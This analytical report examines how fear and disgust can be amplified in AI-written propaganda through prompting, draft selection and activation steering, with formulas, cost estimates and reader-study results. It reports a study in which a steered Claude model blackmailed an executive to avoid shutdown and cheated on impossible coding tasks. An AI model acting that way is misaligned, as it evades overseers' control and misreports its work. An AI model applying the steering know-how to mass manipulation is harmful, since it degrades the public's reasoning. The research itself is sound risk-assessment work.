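# Turning Up Fear and Disgust in AI-Written Persuasion and Propaganda

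## What the concern is and how to break it down

Anyone who runs a language model can influence the emotional tone of the text it writes. The usual way is to ask for that tone, and a request for a frightening story generally produces one. A newer way is to change numbers inside the model while it writes, which requires no retraining and no change to the request. The concern is that propagandists could use either method to make large amounts of text more frightening or make it express more disgust, and that this would make the public easier to persuade.

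Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have built a tool that could be used to turn up fear or disgust in AI-written propaganda, though they wanted to give conversational systems a better-adjusted tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) took a small, downloadable variant of Meta's Llama 3 with "Uncensored" in its name and added a control for each of six emotions. Each control is a single number, called the steering strength or λ. At zero the model writes as usual, and as the number rises, the chosen emotion grows stronger in every reply, whatever the user asked about. Disgust and fear responded most strongly. The concern is that someone with a political grievance and a few hundred social media accounts could use the same kind of control to keep fear high in everything those accounts post.

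In an invented example, a notice reads, "The town pool will close on Monday while staff replace a filter." A setting that turns up fear might change this to "The town pool will close on Monday, because with the old filter nobody can promise that the water is safe for children." One that turns up disgust might have the staff pulling out a filter slimy with weeks of other people's hair. The first version adds a hint of danger and the second adds slime, although Diallo and colleagues describe style as a light filter over unchanged facts. It is hard to make a text more frightening without giving the reader something to be frightened of, so a setting meant to control tone can easily change the content too.

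### What the operator controls

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple units, joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights, which hold what the model learnt, then stay fixed. When someone types a request, the model produces its reply about one word or part of a word at a time, a stage called inference. At each step, the text so far passes through the layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers called activations. Steering adds a pattern of numbers linked to fear or disgust to the activations without changing the weights.

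An operator can do this only with access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the best-known models do not allow. They keep the weights on their own servers and let customers exchange only text with the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. (Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, releases open models itself.) After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what. A hosted service can also mark its output as machine-written, but someone running a private copy can remove the marking. Tse and colleagues expect the loss of these labels to make large persuasion campaigns cheaper.

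Advanced downloadable models tend to trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The largest downloadable models still need substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think misuse at the frontier will mostly come from well-resourced groups. Those requirements are less of a barrier here, though, because Diallo and colleagues needed only an eight-billion-parameter model, a small fraction of the size of the leading ones.

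### Two emotions with different jobs

Fear is a response to impending danger, usually of physical harm, and inclines people to escape or protect themselves. Disgust is a response to contamination and inclines people to reject and avoid the contaminated thing. *Generalization gradients for fear and disgust in human associative learning* summarises earlier research in which fear sharpened and broadened people's attention, while disgust had the opposite effect and made them look less at what revolted them.

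Fear and disgust often have different triggers. *Integrative advances in understanding and treating fears and phobias*, an editorial, describes a survey in which Landová and colleagues presented 60 short scenarios. Electricity and car accidents mostly evoked fear, while bodily waste and worms mostly evoked disgust. Toxic chemicals evoked fear and anger but no disgust, even though they contaminate things. So judging something to be poisonous is not enough to evoke disgust, which seems to require the right kind of object. This matters to a writer trying to make readers feel disgust at something new.

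Disgust extends well beyond rotten food. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* describes a scheme by Rozin and colleagues with four kinds of trigger: foods and smells; reminders of the animal body, such as injections; unwanted contact with strangers; and violations of social norms. Calling strangers or rule-breakers filthy therefore draws on associations that people already have.

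Disgust may also be harder to overcome than fear. *No Way, That's Gross!*, on persuading consumers to eat insects, describes disgust as a "better safe than sorry" response. Eating one rotten fruit does far more harm than refusing a good one, so people reject first, without deliberating. *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust* reports that when therapists expose patients to what troubles them, disgust usually declines more slowly than fear. If political disgust behaved like a phobia, a correction might calm a frightened reader but leave a disgusted one mostly unchanged. That comparison is very uncertain, because treating a phobia of spiders is very different from changing someone's view of a policy.

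Scholars of propaganda single out fear and disgust because speakers have appealed to both before mass violence. Benesch, in *Countering Dangerous Speech*, argues that inflammatory speech prepares people for atrocities by teaching them to see others "as less than human, and as mortal threats". The first idea draws on disgust and the second on fear. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu speakers called Tutsis cockroaches. According to The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), rats and cockroaches are the most common animals in such speech, probably because everyone despises them, and a listener who accepts the comparison may accept treating a person the way one treats a cockroach. Speakers also often tell their own group that the other side is planning an attack. The Dangerous Speech Project describes another theme that combines the two emotions, in which the other group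 violates the purity of one's own and violence becomes a way to survive.

This striking historical pattern cannot show how much of the violence the words caused, or whether more frightening words would have caused more violence.

### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and disinformation

Persuasion, manipulation and deception are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion, the broadest of the three, as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that plants false beliefs. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the target's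 scrutiny.

In this report, propaganda means organised communication meant to influence the public in ways that serve the sender's aims, and it may be entirely true. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. A government leaflet with accurate figures on a neighbouring country's missiles can therefore be propaganda without being disinformation, while a shark sighting invented by a lone prankster is disinformation but hardly propaganda.

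Some scholars define propaganda as manipulative. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) quotes Jowett and O'Donnell, who call propaganda a systematic attempt to "shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior", and cites Stanley's view that it weaponises language against rational deliberation. Huang and Chen prefer a definition that doesn't specify the method. Their definition is more useful here, because under the stricter ones all propaganda would count as manipulative before anyone had examined what its emotional content did.

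Scholars disagree about whether an emotional appeal is manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants to change Tonya's mind about a plan. One of his tactics is to direct her attention to something she fears about the plan and then heighten that fear. Most people would call this manipulative, and one family of theories says it is because Irving uses fear to persuade her where he ought to use reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead locate the fault in concealment, defining manipulation as influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of.

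"Bypassing reason" is hard to define. If it means skipping deliberation altogether, it covers little beyond subliminal advertising as people imagine it, and Irving hasn't done it. If it means any influence that is not an argument, it covers far too much, including graphic smoking warnings, which may tell a smoker nothing new but are not obviously manipulative. Concealment does not fit neatly either, because readers of a steered text can usually see that it is frightening, though not that somebody chose how frightening to make it.

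The opposing view starts from the idea that emotions can be right or wrong for an occasion. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, and that an emotion falls short when it doesn't fit the situation. Fear fits when a flood is coming up the street. A flood warning with all the fear taken out might even serve its readers worse, since it would give them the water level without any sense of how much to care.

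This second view handles the ordinary cases better and also explains what is suspicious about a fader. The operator sets λ, and the model applies the same push to the flood and to the pool filter, so the amount of fear depends on the setting rather than the danger. Gorin, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and a fixed setting applied to every subject comes close to that description. A flood agency that used the same tool only for floods would not face this objection. Disgust toward a group of people is harder to excuse, because it treats them as a contaminant, which they are not.

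Researchers can take measurements without first settling this dispute. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works. The dispute is about process harm, while the evidence in the rest of this report is mostly about outcomes.

### Five links

For emotional amplification to do serious harm by persuading people, five things must all be true:

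1. The model's text changes. It expresses more fear or disgust and remains readable enough to use.
2. Readers perceive the difference.
3. Readers feel the emotion themselves.
4. Their opinions or behaviour move, compared with those of people who read an ordinary version.
5. The text reaches enough people to matter.

Each link can hold while the next one fails. Diallo and colleagues had 190 people rate how much emotion they perceived in steered text. Their ratings are evidence about whether the text changes and whether readers notice, but not about whether readers feel the emotion themselves. A reader may recognise the fear in a text, decide that the writer is exaggerating, and trust it less. If people look away from revolting things, some will also look away from a post that uses disgust.

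Opinions are easier to change in an experiment than in everyday life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that AI-written text measurably changes people's beliefs in laboratory studies, but that evidence from real settings remains limited. Outside the laboratory, being wrong has more serious consequences, and people also hear opposing views.

Reaching people may be the hardest step for a propagandist. According to the same assessment, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. An effect too small to notice in one reader can matter a good deal, but only if the propagandist already has an audience. Suppose, for illustration, that the plain version of a message persuades five readers in a hundred and the frightening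 version persuades six. The added fear then accounts for 20 people among 2,000 readers and 20,000 among two million.

Huang and Chen point out that propaganda can work without persuading anyone, by displaying a regime's strength or by changing what people think others believe. If a town's residents see many posts expressing fear, they might conclude that their neighbours are afraid, even if the posts frightened no one. This still requires many readers, but it can skip the step in the chain where they feel the emotion themselves.

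### Compared with what?

Even if every link held, the concern would still depend on the technique's uplift, which is the difference between what a propagandist can do with it and what the same propagandist could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies a similar idea, marginal risk, to the release of open models.

The nearest alternative to a steering vector is an ordinary prompt. Diallo and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile and can't adjust intensity by degrees, and that a steering vector can capture differences of style that are hard to put into words. These advantages are real for an engineer, but a propagandist may not need them, since someone who wants an alarming post can ask for one, read it, and ask again. Fine control would help most in a campaign that tests posts at many intensities and keeps whichever spread best.

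People can also mistake the advantages of downloading a model for advantages of steering it. A private copy leaves no record with the developer, and its owner can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse. Both are true even if the owner only types a prompt.

People could already write frightening propaganda without AI, so AI-written text should be compared with theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written political propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by people raised it by 23. In another experiment, on policy issues and with 25,982 participants, AI text moved opinion by 9 points and human text by 8. On those figures, AI is about as persuasive as human writers, so most of the advantage it gives propagandists would have to come from lower cost and higher volume.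 The figures don't show whether adding more fear would make AI text more persuasive than human text.

A small uplift can still matter. The Report warns that modest increases in risk from successive model releases can compound, even when each looks acceptable by itself. Comparing each model only with the previous one would miss the total increase.

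## Experiments on models: how fear and disgust are turned up

Experiments on models test the first of the five links, whether the text changes. An operator can change it without retraining in three ways: ask the model for the emotion, have it write several drafts and keep the most emotional one, or add a steering vector to its activations. The first two only require sending requests to the model, so they work on hosted services as well as downloaded models. Most of the research is on steering, but the first two methods are the baselines it has to outperform.

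### Asking for the emotion

An instruction becomes part of the text the model processes at every step, so a request for a frightened tone makes frightened words more likely throughout the reply.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested several kinds of prompt on four downloadable models. The simplest only described the intended emotion. A "few-shot" prompt added short accounts of emotional experiences as examples. Both kinds had versions that asked for more or less intensity, using words such as "slightly" or "intensely". The model then had to describe its feelings, invent a memory and complete ambiguous situations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each answer. With the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o found the intended emotion in an average of 74.6% of answers after the simplest prompt and 84.6% after a few-shot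 prompt, across several emotions.

Asking for high intensity raised both figures by only about three points. Prompting reliably produces the emotion but gives poor control over its intensity.

### Keeping the most emotional draft

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same request produces different texts, some more frightening than others. An operator can generate several drafts, have a second program score each for fear, and keep the highest-scoring one.

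Suppose drafts score 50 out of 100 for fear on average, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten drafts will score about 65 on average, and the best of a hundred about 75. So the first 15 points require ten times as much writing, and the next ten points require ten times as much again. This is practical for someone who wants somewhat more fear, because short texts take little compute to generate, but the number of drafts needed rises steeply for larger increases.

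The method also depends on the scorer. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, used GPT-4o to score emotional intensity and checked a small sample against two human annotators. The correlation was 0.78 for fear and 0.80 for disgust, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for a rough sort. But the more drafts there are, the more likely it is that the scorer misjudged the top-scoring one, for example by giving it a high score for using the word "terrifying" four times.

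Banayeeanzade and colleagues left draft selection out of their comparison, so its rank against the other two methods is unclear. It can be combined with either.

### Adding a steering vector

To make their steering vectors, Diallo and colleagues used GoEmotions, a public collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. They ran the comments through the model, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them separately for each category. The fear vector at layer *i* is the average for the fear comments minus the average for everything else:

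$$v^{(i)} = \bar{a}^{(i)}(\text{fear}) - \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\bar{a}^{(i)}(c_j)$$

Here $\bar{a}^{(i)}$ is a mean activation, and $c_1$ to $c_s$ are the contrast categories: joy, anger, sadness, surprise, disgust and neutral. The subtraction removes what all Reddit comments have in common, such as being informal English, and leaves what is distinctive about the frightened ones. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at each layer:

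$$\hat{a}^{(i)} = a^{(i)} + \lambda v^{(i)}$$

A real layer of this model has thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the fear comments average (4, 1), and there are only two contrast categories, joy at (1, 4) and neutral at (1, 2). The contrast categories average (1, 3), so the fear vector is (4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2). If the model is partway through a sentence and its activations are (2, 2), then:

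- with λ = 0, they stay at (2, 2);
- with λ = 0.2, they become (2.6, 1.6);
- with λ = 1, they become (5, 0), which is further along the fear direction than the average fear comment.

The last case shows why strong steering goes wrong. Steering shifts the activations by the same amount no matter how much fear the sentence already expresses, so it can move them into a region that ordinary text never reaches, where the model hasn't been trained to write.

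The formula averages the categories, so each one counts equally however many comments it has. GoEmotions has 19,440 joyful comments and 17,716 neutral ones but only 881 disgusted ones. If Diallo and colleagues had pooled all the comments, the joyful and neutral ones would have made up about 70% of the contrast and the disgusted ones less than 2%.

The researchers steered every layer and kept the steering strength, λ, between 0 and 0.35 because stronger settings often made the text incoherent. Small values are enough when every layer is steered, since each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already shifted. An automatic classifier scored the fear and disgust in the resulting text from 0 to 1. As λ rose to its maximum, both scores rose from 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0, and human raters noticed the change too.

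Steering towards anger, by contrast, barely raised the anger score but raised the disgust score from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Either the anger vector also carries disgust, or the classifier confuses the two, which is plausible given its reported accuracy of only 66%. In either case, an operator who relies on an automatic score may not know which emotion they have turned up.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

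*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these vectors. It comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and extracts vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The model could not use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so a story about fear had to convey it through details like trembling hands. The researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

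A vector made this way can also reflect things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which its activations varied. The dialogues contained no emotion, so this variation had to come from something else, and the researchers removed those directions from every emotion vector. In the two-number example, if the activations for neutral texts varied only in the second number, the fear vector (3, −2) would become (3, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

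Several tests suggest that the vectors represent meaning. In one, a user had taken some Tylenol, felt great and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

The researchers then added the vectors to the model's activations to test their effects. When the model completed "He feels", adding an emotion's vector made the matching word more likely and most of the others less likely. When asked "What just happened?", the model did not recount events from the stories, so the vectors did not simply encode those events. In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities. Steering with 35 different vectors while it read the options changed its choices, with "blissful" making an activity more attractive and "hostile"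 making it less so.

The vectors affected the model's decisions as well as its wording. In one test scenario, the model read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of trials when pushed slightly towards "desperate", and in none when pushed equally far towards "calm".

The study gives less reason to think that fear and disgust can be controlled separately. When the researchers sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, "afraid" and "disgusted" fell into one group with "surprised" and "embarrassed", while "contemptuous" and "scornful" fell into the group for anger. Ten groups is a coarse division, and the two emotions still have their own vectors. But the disgust that propaganda directs at people may be closer to contempt than to revulsion at spoiled food, so a vector labelled "disgusted" might not capture it well.

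### Downloadable models

Outsiders cannot steer Claude this way, but similar structures exist in models that anyone can download. Almost a year earlier, in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had studied 26 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, in English and Chinese. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, each tending to respond to one idea. They built steering vectors from the features that responded to each emotion's name and up to ten closely related words. This approach needs no labelled comments or stories.

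Both teams found that the emotions were arranged mainly by pleasantness and intensity, as in psychological studies of people. Since the two studies used different models and methods, this finding probably doesn't depend on a particular model or method. Wu and colleagues also found that their vectors changed the emotional tone of the models' output.

In August 2026, Yong and colleagues tested eight emotions at three strengths on three downloadable models. They gave each model a scenario and had it answer twice, once neutrally and once with vivid emotion, and derived the vectors from the difference between the two answers. Pairing the answers helps to separate the emotion from the subject, because both are about the same scenario. They steered only the final layer, and GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 100. The scores for fear and disgust were:

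| Model | Emotion | Unsteered | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Fear | 77.8 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| | Disgust | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fear | 79.3 | 82.0 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| | Disgust | 51.3 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 70 billion | Fear | 78.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| | Disgust | 56.1 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 77.6 |

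Fear rose by only about 9 to 11 points because it started high, while disgust started lower and rose more. The scenarios were written to evoke the emotion, so even unsteered answers to frightening scenarios expressed a lot of fear.

More steering gives more emotion on average across emotions, but not for every emotion in every model. Yong and colleagues describe the relationship as monotonic, meaning that emotional intensity always rises with steering strength. However, Llama's disgust score fell from 61.6 to 54.2 between the first and second strength settings, and the smaller Qwen model's fear score did not change between them.

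One step of the published procedure subtracts each emotion's average shift from the individual shifts, which is meant to remove irrelevant variation. But other researchers use that average as the steering vector. The steered scores still rose, so the team may have run a different procedure from the one they describe.

The steering strengths in these studies are not comparable. Diallo and colleagues multiply the vector they get from the averages without rescaling it, Banayeeanzade and colleagues first rescale theirs to a length of one, and Sofroniew and colleagues measure the push relative to the typical size of the model's activations. A strength of 0.5 would be far too much for Diallo and colleagues, but it would do very little for Banayeeanzade and colleagues if they steered only a couple of layers.

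### What a fear vector costs

Making a fear vector means running labelled text through the model once. GoEmotions has 814 fear comments, which Diallo and colleagues limited to 300 tokens each, for a maximum of 814 × 300 = 244,200 tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an eight-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion. The total is:

244,200 × 16 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

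If a rented graphics processor performs 100 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the job takes about 39 seconds and costs about two cents.

The formula also requires averages for the contrast categories. Comments in those categories and the fear comments total 53,994, or at most 16.2 million tokens. Processing them would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would run in 43 minutes and cost about $1.44. The same run yields vectors for all six emotions, since each vector combines the same averages in a different way. These figures are upper limits for the assumed speed and price, because most Reddit comments are far shorter than 300 tokens.

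Using the vector takes almost no extra compute. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each, already performs 16 billion operations per token, and using the vector requires about 131,000 further additions.

Most of the effort goes into finding settings that work. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried more than 15,000 configurations across all their methods, and they describe finding the right layers and strength as non-trivial. An operator working with one model and one emotion would need to try far fewer, but someone would still have to read the output.

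Retraining is also cheap. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, training it further on a small set of examples. All their experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and the longest took four hours, or about $8 at the price assumed above. Avoiding retraining is therefore only a small advantage for someone using a model of this size.

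### Does steering beat prompting?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues made the most direct comparison for emotions. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o also rated how fluent and coherent the text was, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Answers with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
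| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector in all layers, moderate strength | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

An instruction with examples produced the intended emotion more often than any version of steering that left the text readable. Strong steering of all layers produced it most often, but the text scored 1.7 out of 5 for coherence and would be useless as propaganda. The pattern was the same in the other three models, and human annotators ranked the methods in a similar order on a sample of the answers.

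Steering controlled the intensity of emotion better than prompting did. Raising the steering strength increased the emotion, whereas different wordings of a prompt produced about the same amount. This supports Diallo and colleagues' claim that steering can adjust emotion by degrees. They steered every layer, however, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues got the best balance of emotion and quality by steering a few middle layers.

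How well steering works also depends on what the operator wants the model to do. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours, again with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They did not test fear or disgust. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting scored 87.9. But for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, and for character types such as pirates, the scores were 67.1 and 88.7. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a general disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a particular character requires. An emotional tone is probably more like a disposition, which would favour steering. But if a fake account also has to sound like a retired nurse from a particular town, its operator would still have to prompt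 for that knowledge.

Steering also made the models' answers less relevant and less coherent. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. These averages probably exaggerate the problem, because Bas and Novak tried many steering strengths, including some that nobody would choose after seeing the results. Even so, the loss of relevance matters for persuasion, because a post about a water bill, for example, has to stay on that subject.

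*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, November 2026) tests whether steering can replace a particular emotional prompt. Fan gave a model descriptions of 100 real people and had it answer questionnaires as each of them. In the prompted version, the model first wrote about a time when it had felt grateful or had lacked control. In the steered version, it instead received a vector made from human essays on the same theme. For gratitude, steering matched the prompt's effect on reported emotion at a strength of about 2.7 and overshot it at higher strengths. For lack of control, even the weakest setting Fan tried, 1.8, overshot. At the strongest setting, about a quarter of the questionnaires were unusable. A strength that works for one emotion may therefore not suit another.

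Prompting can specify what readers should fear, an advantage these scores don't measure. In the town pool example, a prompt can direct the fear at the old filter and away from the staff. A fear vector doesn't specify a target, so the target has to come from whatever the model is writing about.

The vectors often depend on prompting. Yong and colleagues made theirs from answers the model wrote when asked for vivid emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues made theirs from stories they asked the model to write. In both cases, the model could already produce the emotion on request. Yong and colleagues' main results compare steered answers with unsteered ones, not with the prompted answers, so they can't show that the vector added anything a prompt could not.

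For most propagandists, then, steering adds little to a good prompt except finer control over intensity. An operator could use both at once. The most useful measurement would be how much fear a vector adds to text that a good prompt has already made frightening, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the methods separately. Steering might also keep the tone steadier over a long conversation, because it acts on every word, while a prompt's influence can fade as the text grows.

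### Does the content change too?

Steering a model's emotion appears to change what it says as well as its tone. Yong and colleagues tested this on the smaller Qwen model by measuring how similar in meaning the steered and unsteered answers were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.92 at the lowest steering strength, 0.89 at the middle one and 0.80 at the highest. GPT-4o's ratings of consistency fell further, from 100 to 77.

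Some of this drop probably comes from random variation rather than steering. The model chooses words partly at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ. Yet the unsteered answers have a similarity of exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers compared each one with itself. The further decline between the lowest and highest strengths is better evidence of steering's effect, because random variation affects both equally.

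In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user tells Claude that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely suggests coincidence and proposes a way to test the claim. When steered towards "loving", it calls the paintings a profound gift. When steered away from "calm", it tells the user that they are having a breakdown and must see a psychiatrist immediately. In the same set of tests, steering towards "afraid" made the model's replies harsher.

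Steering can also make a model less accurate. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models questions that contained false information and found that those steered towards joy or anger were less likely to correct it. If fear has the same effect, a model steered towards fear would be less likely to correct a propagandist's false premise. Emotional steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

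Fan found that steering changed answers to questions with little connection to the emotion. A vector for feeling in control reduced how much the simulated people said they wanted life to be predictable, although the equivalent writing task had no reliable effect on that answer. The vector came from whole essays, so it contained their subject matter as well as their emotion, and the subject matter may have caused the change.

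Steering can change the content of a model's output without changing its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Yet in the example they publish, its writing shows no clear sign of desperation. Checking only the tone of steered text could therefore miss other effects.

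### Does steering make a model try to persuade?

Chang and colleagues tested whether steering Qwen2.5 would make it start persuading people without being instructed to. They used 600 claims that ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and the researchers checked whether the model tried to change the user's mind.

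They steered the model towards "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination", which are traits rather than emotions. The traits appeared in its answers, but steering did not consistently make it try to persuade more often. The largest increase they highlight from steering single layers was on conspiracy theories, where the hallucination vector raised the rate of persuasion attempts from 24% to 28%. In most other categories, the rate fell slightly. Even a vector made from examples of persuasion had no reliable effect.

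Fine-tuning the model on examples of evil behaviour raised the share of the time it argued for conspiracy theories from 23% to 70%, and for plainly harmful claims from zero to 82%. Fine-tuning it on honest arguments about harmless subjects also raised the figure for conspiracy theories, to 59%.

Fear and disgust vectors might behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect that turning up an emotion would by itself make a chatbot write propaganda. That offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because a propagandist can ask the model to persuade. The study also counted attempts to persuade, whether or not they would have changed anyone's mind.

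## Reader studies: whether people notice and reason worse

Readers notice when steering increases the fear or disgust in a text, but the change is modest at settings that keep the text easy to read. When researchers had models add emotion to bad arguments, readers became somewhat worse at identifying the flaws but found the arguments hardly more convincing. Most of this evidence comes from two studies, one of steering and one of prompting.

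### How strongly readers perceived the emotion

Diallo and colleagues recruited 227 people online and kept 190, excluding those who failed a test of recognising emotion in text or finished suspiciously fast. All were native English speakers. The steered Llama model responded to 19 prompts, such as comparing coffee with tea, inventing a fairy tale and giving an opinion on the role of government. It wrote 48 versions of each response, one for each of six emotions at each of eight steering strengths. The six unsteered versions were identical. Each participant read all 48 versions for one prompt in random order and rated each version for all six emotions and for clarity, on scales from 0 to 7.

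The average ratings for texts steered towards disgust and fear were:

| Steering strength (λ) | Disgust, when steered towards disgust | Clarity of those texts | Fear, when steered towards fear | Clarity of those texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
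| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Across the full range of settings, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and perceived fear from 0.85 to 4.80. But the strongest settings would be of little use to an operator, especially for disgust, where clarity fell by more than half.

Clarity stayed steady up to a steering strength of about 0.15 and then began to fall. An operator who wants fully clear text is therefore limited to a disgust rating of about 2 and a fear rating of about 2.2, roughly a third of the full increase. At 0.20, disgust reaches 3.21 and clarity drops by 0.86 points, while fear reaches 2.53 and clarity drops by 0.36. This makes 0.15 to 0.20 a reasonable range, though it is too cautious for fear. At 0.25, fear reaches 4.03 and the text is only about half a point less clear than unsteered text. Going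 beyond 0.25 isn't worthwhile for disgust, because the next step adds 0.06 points of disgust and removes 1.19 points of clarity.

Each of these averages comes from 190 people but only 19 texts, one for each prompt. The jump in fear between 0.20 and 0.25 may therefore be partly due to the particular texts the model wrote. The participants also knew the study was about emotion and read dozens of versions of the same answer, which made differences easier to see. Someone scrolling past a single post has nothing to compare it with and would probably notice less.

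Individual readers disagreed a good deal. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.43 for disgust and 0.36 for fear, where 1 means perfect consistency. Averaging ten people's ratings raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.81. So the average shift is real, but an operator's own reading of the text is a poor guide to how an audience will see its tone.

At least one smaller human evaluation of activation steering preceded the study by Diallo and colleagues, who call theirs the first. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of empathy and negotiation, three annotators rated the emotional quality of steered dialogue up to 1.12 points higher than that of unsteered dialogue on a five-point scale.

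### A trap in the headline effect sizes

In their abstract, Diallo and colleagues report that moderate steering strengths reliably amplify emotions, "with the strongest effects for disgust" (0.616) and fear (0.540). These numbers measure the effect of which emotion the researchers steered towards, not the effect of increasing the steering strength, λ.

The numbers are values of partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size:

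$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in the ratings that goes with one factor, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. Diallo and colleagues calculated it separately for each factor and for the two in combination:

| Ratings | Which emotion the model was steered towards | Steering strength | Combination of the two |
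|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |

The 0.616 means that, averaged over all steering strengths, disgust ratings differed greatly between texts steered towards disgust and texts steered towards other emotions, such as joy and sadness. The figures for steering strength are much smaller, at 0.291 and 0.113.

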